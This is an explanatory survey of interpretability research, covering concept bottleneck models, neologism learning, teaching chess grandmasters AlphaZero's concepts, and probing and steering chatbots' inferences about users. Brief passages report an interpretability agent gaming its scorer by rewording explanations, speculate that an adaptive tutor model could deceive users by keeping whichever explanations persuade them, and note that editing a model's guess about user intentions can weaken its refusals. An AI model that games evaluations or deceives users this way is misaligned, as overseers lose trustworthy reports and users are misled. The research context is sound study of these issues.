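The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On X-rays, the bottleneck model's average error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. When classifying pictures of 200 bird species, it got 19.9% wrong and the standard network got 17.5% wrong. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck models also identified concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to a standard network. They got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes.

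However, the researchers simulated the corrections without a radiologist by copying the right values from the dataset, so the results reflect error-free corrections. Real corrections may also take more work because concepts are often correlated, and someone who marks a bone spur as absent may have to adjust the joint narrowing too. For this reason, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes versions that model these correlations.

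### Information that leaks past the names

Replacing a network's concept values with the correct ones can make its answer worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the X-ray task, giving the concept labels very little weight in training, this replacement slightly increased the error.

Leakage could explain this. The second stage receives numbers, which can carry information beyond their labels. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a value of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A person reads both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the person sets both values to 1, that information disappears. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. Changing the concept's value affects the output exactly as the model's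 own accounting predicts, but the person changing it doesn't know they are also changing something about gender.

One remedy is to train the second stage on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates, so it never learns to use the extra decimals. Koh and colleagues found that models trained this way gained the most when someone corrected all the concepts, but did slightly worse without any corrections.

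Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. A designer can add a side channel, a direct path from the input to the answer, for whatever the list omits. But the side channel may also carry the listed concepts, and then correcting one of them no longer removes the influence of its original value. Incomplete lists are a particular problem for text because, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out, the useful concepts often depend on the task and context and are hard to list in advance.

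### The two-way visual interface of 2024

People can take concepts from the network itself, rather than choosing them beforehand, and correct how the network combines them. In *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) cut pictures of each class into patches and grouped the patches that an image classifier represented similarly. Each group became a visual concept, such as a ship's deck. They linked the most important concepts for each class in a graph, and trained a second network to imitate the classifier using these graphs. Users could see from the second network's gradients which concepts and links counted for or against a class.

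The user could then edit the graph. For one aircraft carrier, the user replaced a piece of background with the "island", the tower on the deck. For another, they replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. A new graph network learned from the edited graphs, and further training transferred its predictions to the original classifier.

The classifier's accuracy on the three carriers it had confused rose from 69% to 74%, from 71% to 76% and from 59% to 66%. The same procedure without human edits brought no improvement, and accuracy on the other 27 classes stayed about the same. The loop therefore seems to have worked in both directions. But each class had only 70 test pictures, so each gain amounts to three to five pictures and could partly be luck.

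### Language models with a concept layer

A language model needs far more concepts than an X-ray classifier. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B with a library of 33,732 concept labels. To make the library, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. Another model then labelled the training data of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

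Steerling-8B has its concept layer just before the step that scores possible tokens. The score for a token y is a plain sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part no concept accounts for. If "medicine" adds 3.0 to the score for "patient", "formal tone" adds 0.5 and the remainder is 0.5, the score is 4.0. Removing "medicine" at that step lowers it to exactly 1.0. A probe that detects "medicine" doesn't guarantee how much the score would change if the concept were removed.

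Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. As smaller models were scaled up, the penalty from the concept layer did not grow, and the concepts matched their labels more closely. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concept layer.

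To check whether people would recognise the concepts, the researchers also showed nine people only the words most typical of the passages with a given label. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. In a second round, with 34 concepts, separate ratings showed that the automatic labels fitted these words about as well as names people had written. This is good evidence that the labels describe the training text, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because the participants never saw what the corresponding numbers do inside the model.

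A model with a fixed concept library can still form concepts of its own. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands that no one had supplied, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode characters. People had to name these afterwards. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts that contributed most to harmful outputs and suppressing them while the model runs.

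In these systems, a person can still change only the values of the listed concepts. *Chat-CBM* (2025) loosens this restriction by using a frozen language model as the second stage. Because the model takes the concepts as words, the user can also delete a concept or add one that the designers left out.

### Teaching a finished model a new word

Concept layers require control over training, which most people who use a model don't have. Neologism learning adds a word to an existing model and leaves everything else unchanged. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used this procedure on Google's Gemma-3-4B:

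1. Add a new token to the vocabulary and start its embedding as a copy of a neutral word's, such as "accurate". People may write the token as "~short", but the model receives only the embedding.
2. Add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to ordinary questions.
3. Pair each question with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that shows the model's usual behaviour.
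4. Freeze all the model's weights and adjust only the new embedding, so that the chosen responses become more likely.

The training objective, in simplified notation, is to minimise

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

where r⁺ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the chosen response, r⁻ is the same for the rejected one, β is a fixed scale, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term widens the gap between the two responses. The second makes sure that the chosen response itself becomes more likely, since the gap could also widen if both became less likely. At the start, r⁺ and r⁻ are 0 and L is 1.39. With β = 0.2, it falls to 0.18 once r⁺ reaches 10 and r⁻ reaches −5.

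Because the weights stay frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Unlike a steering vector, a new word can be used simply by including it in a prompt.

The researchers trained words for seven behaviours, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

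gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. Across all seven behaviours, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap. The average was 70% when the researchers trained the words only to make the chosen responses likely, without any rejected ones.

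### Asking the model what the word means

The training examples never define the new word, but the model can often describe it. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalisation. They asked Gemma for synonyms and longer descriptions, and started its replies with phrases such as "Ok, here's a list of 5 synonyms". For a word that stood for incorrect answers, Gemma described incomplete or incoherent responses, "like a digital shrug".

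Such descriptions could be confabulation, so the researchers tested them by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measured whether the description produced the same behaviour. For the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into one instruction.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
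|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Figures above 100% mean that the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples. The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but partly because of Gemini. It may have detected the frequent use of "like" from how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than from any description of the habit.

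The method grew out of an early experiment in which the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma wrongly explained that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and offered "lack" among the synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, the researchers first took this for a negative result. Then they tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer". When asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples.

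The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer shrank from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work for models but look odd or unrelated to people. The researchers relied on their own sense of English for the "machine-only" part and didn't ask other people what a "lack answer" might be. Some might well guess that it leaves things out. Even so, anyone who judged the synonym only by how sensible it looked would have wrongly rejected it.

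A new word can also carry a concept from the model to people. In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the responses it had scored lowest, so people could learn something about its standards from the word. The effect was modest. Answers meant to be extremely good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and answers meant to be the opposite averaged 3.2.

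### Later tests

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the procedure on Mistral 7B with two new words, one for short answers and one for answers suited to children. They compared using these words with giving the model the instruction that had produced the training examples.

| Method | Short answers: gap closed | Answers for children: gap closed |
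|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Plain instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The words also outperformed a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts over 800 times as many numbers, but Park and colleagues had not searched for the best fine-tuning settings, and their fine-tuned models often got stuck repeating themselves. The poor result for the two words together is more worrying, because combining words is a large part of what makes a vocabulary useful. When asked about the children's word, Mistral also produced made-up words such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new token, which had never appeared in the responses Mistral trained on.

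Researchers have also used a new word to find out what a steering vector means to a model. They made an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5 7B from evil and normal responses, then trained a word on text that the model wrote under the vector's influence. The model described this word mainly as existential dread, with only a hint of evil. To test this description, the researchers prompted the model to express dread but not evil. The resulting text matched the vector about as strongly as the steered text did, but a judge gave it an evil score of only 19 out of 100, compared with 93 for the steered text. A "sycophancy" vector was closer to warmth. A word trained on the original evil responses did mean evil, so the mismatch seems to come from the vector. These results come from one small model, and similarity to a single direction leaves out most of what a text contains. However, the usual tests of the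 vector had all given the expected results, and the researchers had reason to suspect its label was wrong only because of the new word.

### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people cannot understand AI with existing words alone, because human and machine concepts differ. A new word lets both people and AI refer to a concept before anyone fully understands it. New words also encourage a useful level of detail. People stop using words that are too specific to come up often, and words that apply to everything convey no information, so the words that stay in use fall somewhere between a record of every activation and a vague remark about behaviour.

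Some expect this problem to disappear as models grow, because larger models write better poems and code, which suggests that their concepts may be converging with ours. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this holds only until machines surpass human ability, after which they will have concepts that people don't have, as AlphaZero already does in chess. Experiments offer some support for both views. Steerling-8B's concepts matched human labels better at larger scale, but its training rewarded that match, so the finding may not apply to ordinary models. The word "lack" worked in both Gemma and Gemini, which suggests that models' concepts can converge with each other without converging with people's. However, both are Google models and may have learnt from similar data.

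A stronger objection to new words is that longer descriptions in existing words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but consider it too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This shows that new words are convenient, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody can understand AI without them.

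The Gemma results are inconclusive because the researchers created all seven behaviours with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," so English was bound to have words for them. In the Mistral experiment, the plain instruction worked as well as one new word and better than the other. Stronger models may not need a trained embedding. When Hewitt and colleagues instead put ten examples of each concept in the prompt, this closed only 46% of the gap on five behaviours for Gemma, but 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

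The best evidence for new words comes from a concept that is hard to describe in English, namely responses that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers, the five examples worked better than the new word, 92% to 74%. So new words may help most where people have no description to offer. But the researchers did not test whether a good long description would have worked as well.

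Others think researchers need a complete map of a model's circuits, which would make words for its concepts unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can keep up with growing models, and point out that mapping every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* did not lead biologists to understand it. The worm's map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, whereas researchers have every weight of a neural network and still don't understand it, which arguably strengthens the comparison. But a new word serves a different purpose from a circuit map, since it lets a person ask for a behaviour but doesn't explain the mechanism that produces it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

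### How to tell that a new word has failed

The simplest failure is a word that has no effect on the model's answers. A user can test for this by asking new questions with and without the word and comparing the answers. They should also check whether the answers are still accurate, since a model could learn to be brief by leaving out useful information.

A new word may also work only in the phrasing used in training. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with a single phrasing, the average gap closed fell from 101% in that phrasing to 75% across a mix that included others, and to 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training with ten phrasings and six negated ones raised the average to 96% across the mix and 76% for combined words. A user can test for this problem by rephrasing the request, asking for the opposite, and combining the word with others before relying on it.

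If the word works but the model's description of it doesn't, the problem is in the description. This happened with the word for frequent use of "like", which closed 103% of the gap, while its description closed 32%. Nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learnt from examples, so users can't assume that a fluent description is correct.

The hardest failure to notice is a description that passes the test for the wrong reason. The word for wrong answers came from responses with factual errors, but its description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to refuse to engage. The description closed 127% of the gap because the judge scored only how wrong the answers were, and gibberish counted as very wrong. Reading a few of the answers would have shown that they were meaningless rather than mistaken.

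## Teaching people the concepts a model uses

A person can use a new word in a prompt to get the behaviour it stands for without learning the concept behind it. Teaching someone the concept changes their representation rather than the model's. The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts was in chess, where machines have long been stronger than people.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach top chess players concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the line the search selects.

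### From lines of play to concept vectors

Since nobody could supply labelled examples of unknown concepts, as TCAV requires, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences. From a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it builds up some concept, the activations along that line should contain more of the concept. The researchers therefore looked for a vector v that solves

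minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in the worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which suits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. (A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so the method needs some margin between the two sides to rule it out.)

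Suppose the activations at two successive steps are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0, 0) qualifies because its dot product with the activations is higher along the preferred line at both steps, 2 compared with 1 at the first and 3 compared with 1 at the second. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails because its dot product at the second step is 1 along the preferred line and 2 along the worse one.

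Some plans work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branched off later in the game, because each extra comparison rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 60% against the weaker. To choose layers, the researchers ran the network on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. At layer 19, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for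 the human games. The difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, though a direction does not necessarily correspond to a concept.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. However, a layer can hold a familiar concept in a form that a simple test misses.

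### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors represented ideas that people already knew, or fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples:

1. They searched for other positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same conditions for v. These served as examples of the concept.
2. As the student, they took the latest version from earlier in AlphaZero's training that agreed with the final version's best move in less than 20% of these positions.
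3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples.
4. They tested it on the rest.

To check whether students improved simply by copying a stronger player, the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less. Students that had studied a concept also did better on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught some general chess. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

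The novelty test measured whether v was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers approximated v using the main directions in the network's activations for each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both tests. "Novel" here means poorly represented in the network's activations for recorded human games. A grandmaster could already know an idea that rarely appears in those games.

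### Four grandmasters

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts that the others did not. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

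| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have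 in common, so the player may have learned something that nobody has put into words.

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because if the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. This is still evidence of a real improvement, but it is much weaker, especially as the 13 results come from only four people.

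The small sample makes it hard to estimate how much other players would improve, but is less of a problem for showing that some experts can. The lack of a control group matters more, because without one the study can't show that the players learned these particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, despite the random assignment, or the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations in unrelated positions, as one copy of the student network did.

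Evidence from Go covers far more people but is less controlled. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, which is course notes, describes a 2023 study in which Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, the players' decisions improved, as measured by a superhuman program, and new moves became more common and better. The data can't show which concepts the players learned or how much of the improvement AlphaGo caused.

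### A teacher that adapts to the student

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's answers but not question them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) had already criticised explanations that take no account of who receives them or what should happen if that person finds a fault.

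In the agentic interpretability that Kim and colleagues propose, the model would also take the initiative and adapt its teaching to the user. It could simply take into account that the user earlier said they had never heard of gravitational waves, or it could keep an explicit record of what the user does and doesn't understand.

Kim and colleagues' main example is an imagined AlphaZero that can talk, which they did not build or test. It would set tasks in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, meaning tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. For a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, the model would name a new concept "super_chess_37", design puzzles around that difficulty and answer the player's questions.

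Ayonrinde similarly argues that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and effectively communicated. He argues that researchers who study the mechanisms inside networks have concentrated on faithfulness. An accurate circuit diagram is of little use to someone who lacks the concepts it refers to. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends on the person's purpose as well as their existing concepts. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour.

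Ayonrinde's remedy is concept enrichment, which uses the model's representations to teach the person new concepts. He proposes two forms. In pre-explanation learning, the person learns a concept before receiving an explanation that relies on it. For instance, a player who had learned the bishop manoeuvre from examples might then follow an account of AlphaZero's plan that would have meant little before. Mechanistic Socratic explanation teaches through questioning, much as Kim and colleagues' imagined tutor would. Questioning reveals what the person has misunderstood, which a fixed set of examples can't do.

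### When the person is part of the method

In a teaching conversation, the person's replies determine what the model does next, so two people may receive quite different explanations, whereas two researchers who run the same probe on the same activations get the same result. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and consider it the main obstacle to evaluation. It makes results hard to reproduce and the effect of any one change to the method hard to isolate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism, that an interpretation depends on the path the conversation took.

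Kim and colleagues suggest testing on language models during development and on people only at the end. This is cheaper, but a language model may already have the concept that people lack, which would make the teaching look more effective than it is. They also recommend that the model write a summary after each conversation that others can check.

The model doing the teaching may also explain itself incorrectly. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences but struggle to state the rules they follow. Adapting to the user could make a false explanation more convincing, because a model that tracks what persuades a person can drop the explanations the person resists and keep the ones they accept, whether or not they are true. If the model were deceptive, its information about the user would also help it deceive them.

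Kim and colleagues propose testing people's predictions, because asking people whether they feel they understand would not reveal the problem. Let f(x) be the value of a machine concept for an input x, such as whether the model would rate a response as good. After the conversation, the person sees new inputs and guesses f(x), and the researchers compare the guesses with the model's actual ratings. If the person has learned from the model that flowery language raises its ratings, when length actually does, their guesses should be wrong for long, plain responses. The test works only if the new inputs include such cases and someone can compute f. If nobody can, the researchers would measure the person's performance at a task instead, for example with a chess player's Elo rating.

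### Several rounds of explanation against one

Most experiments on whether interaction improves explanations have used AI agents as the learners. The explanations usually describe features, the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. In the standard one-shot method, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they share. A second model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature.

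*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) gave the explaining model several rounds to form a hypothesis, test it on new text, observe how strongly the feature responds and revise its explanation. On features that are hard to interpret, prediction accuracy was 7.7% higher with these explanations than with existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to parallels between concepts. They infer that some features considered beyond human understanding may just be hard to explain in one attempt. *SAGE* (2025) also tests repeatedly, but develops several explanations at once because one feature may respond to several unrelated patterns.

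Other results are less encouraging. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and compared it with Delphi, a widely used one-shot tool, on 27 features. The agent's explanations scored 81.6% on average and Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts who investigated the same features by hand scored 67.6%.

The scores may reflect the test more than the quality of the explanations. Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which let the scoring model identify 97.5% of passages correctly. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think qualifications confuse the scorer, even when they make an explanation more accurate. Their agent also adapted to the scorer. In one run, it used 45 attempts to reword an explanation for a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further.

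*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's repeated analysis with one-shot analysis on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent ran an average of 4.5 rounds per component but matched the published explanations about as well as a single pass did. But the published explanations were not always reliable. Researchers had labelled one attention component a "previous-token head", yet in a sample of 150 texts it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to have memorised the published answer for at least one circuit.

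It is therefore unclear how much several rounds help even an AI agent, and what helps an agent may not help a person. One of Delphi's explanations listed days of the week and times in 89 words, when the pattern was information about time in formal event announcements. A language model can use such a list to make predictions, but a person would probably learn more from the shorter description.

### Playing better and understanding the model

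Because the correct answer was AlphaZero's move, the grandmasters could improve their scores by getting better at chess or by getting better at predicting AlphaZero. Positions where AlphaZero makes a mistake would distinguish between these, because a player who had only become stronger would choose the better move, while one who understood AlphaZero could predict the mistake. The study did not include this test, so its results are better evidence of improved skill at these puzzles than of insight into the network.

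Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, directly tested how well people predict a model's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question such as "Do all birds fly?", a "robot's" answer to it, and a follow-up question such as "Do some birds fly?". They had to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, regardless of their own beliefs. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer. The robot was GPT-4, and the study used 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each.

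The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also helped language models that did the same task. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers unaided. The size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the questions. Some of the human participants' improvement may have come from practice, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase. The participants read a fixed explanation, so the result does not show whether a conversation would have taught them more.

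A person can predict a model's outputs accurately without understanding how the model produces them. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the one would predict most of its sums correctly, because that method gives the right answers, but would be wrong about how the model adds. To detect this error, a test would need to include either sums that the model's real procedure gets wrong but carrying the one gets right, or an intervention on the model's activations whose effect the person has to predict.

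Other human studies measure different benefits. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who had built and debugged a training system rated 54 hypotheses about it for clarity and helpfulness. They preferred descriptions of groups of related features to descriptions of single features. These ratings show what experts find useful, but experts can find a false hypothesis clear and helpful. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with separate groups of participants that measures how often people correctly judge whether a model's answer is right, and how often their feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer. This tests whether communication works in both directions, though a person who knows the subject could do well without knowing anything about the model.

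No one seems to have tested whether people get better at predicting a model's behavior when it adapts its teaching to them over several turns. A study could give one group an adaptive conversation, another a fixed explanation of similar length, and a third only examples of the model's answers. Testing all three groups on the task and on predicting the model's mistakes would show whether the conversation taught people about the subject, the model or both.

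## How a model can read what a person has in mind

A tutor that adapts to its student has to estimate what the student knows and misunderstands. A model can get this information from what a person writes, the choices they make, or recordings of their brain, each closer to the person's internal state than the last.

### Guesses about the user

Language models infer a good deal about people from ordinary conversation. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model may infer that the user is French and give the rate for the euro, without stating the inference.

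In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard that lets users see and change what Llama 2 Chat 13B encodes about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real conversations labelled with these traits, so they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played the users. To read a trait, they added an unfinished statement to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at the statement's last token. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of unseen synthetic conversations.

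To change the model's representation of the user, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message and used the weights as steering vectors in ten layers. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same question, for example one steered towards high socioeconomic status and one towards low, and had to identify which was which. It was right for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions per trait. With the reading probes as steering vectors, it was right for only 80% to 93%, although those probes were slightly better at reading the traits. Steering sometimes had odd effects, as when the researchers set the user's status to low and the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered them before.

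Nineteen people then used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They had an ordinary chat window for one task, a dashboard for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns, the dashboard matched their reported age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

A wrong entry on the dashboard can mean that the probe misread the model or that the model guessed wrong about the user. One man's dashboard listed him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the probe had probably read the model correctly. For someone who wants to correct the model, it is more useful for the probe to be accurate about the model's guess than about the user.

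Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting his status to low. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. These findings may overstate what happens in normal use, since a pinned setting pushes the activations in a way that an ordinary conversation might not. Participants strongly wanted to see the model's guesses (6.1 out of 7), though five called the experience uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Most participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

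### Better ways to read and correct the guesses

A model's guess about a user can differ from the truth, so researchers need a way to measure the guess itself. Choi and colleagues inferred it from the model's behaviour. They asked the model a follow-up question, such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?", and had another model judge what the answer implied about the user. They then trained LatentQA decoders to predict these revealed beliefs from activations. On real conversations, the decoder named the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it predicted that belief more accurately than the user's actual gender.

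Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained reading and writing together:

1. A frozen model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for instance about their income. Its probabilities for the options, b, are the guess to reproduce.
2. A matrix A compresses the model's activation h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
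3. A second copy of the model receives the question but not the conversation. A matrix B adds the compressed information to its activation, which becomes h′ = h_S + Bv, where h_S is the copy's own activation.
4. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise D_KL(b ‖ b̂). This measures how far the copy's probabilities b̂ are from b, and it is zero when they match.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user has to come through v. To change the guess from "male" to "female", software makes a steering vector from the average v for each and adds it through B.

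On Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the intended trait of the user. The same method applied to the uncompressed activations changed 21%, and a random vector changed 13%. On two other models, the advantage over uncompressed activations was smaller, at 23 and 13 percentage points. The edits also changed the model's answers about the other twelve traits in 37% of cases, so someone who corrects the model's estimate of their income may unknowingly alter its estimate of their education.

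The thirteen traits include the user's apparent emotional state, trust in AI and intentions. Changing the model's guess about the user's intentions changed how readily it refused requests. A control that lets people correct every trait in their own profile could therefore weaken a model's safeguards.

Holmov and colleagues also question the use of artificial training data. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. The comparison favours these probes because both their training and the test used the model's own answers as the correct labels. Still, the drop from 0.99 to 0.43 is large enough to cast doubt on probes trained only on artificial data.

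In all three models, the average v decoded as a man from Europe with a middle income and no political leaning, mostly with low confidence. A similar default in Llama 2 would help explain why the dashboard was less accurate for women, but Holmov and colleagues studied newer models.

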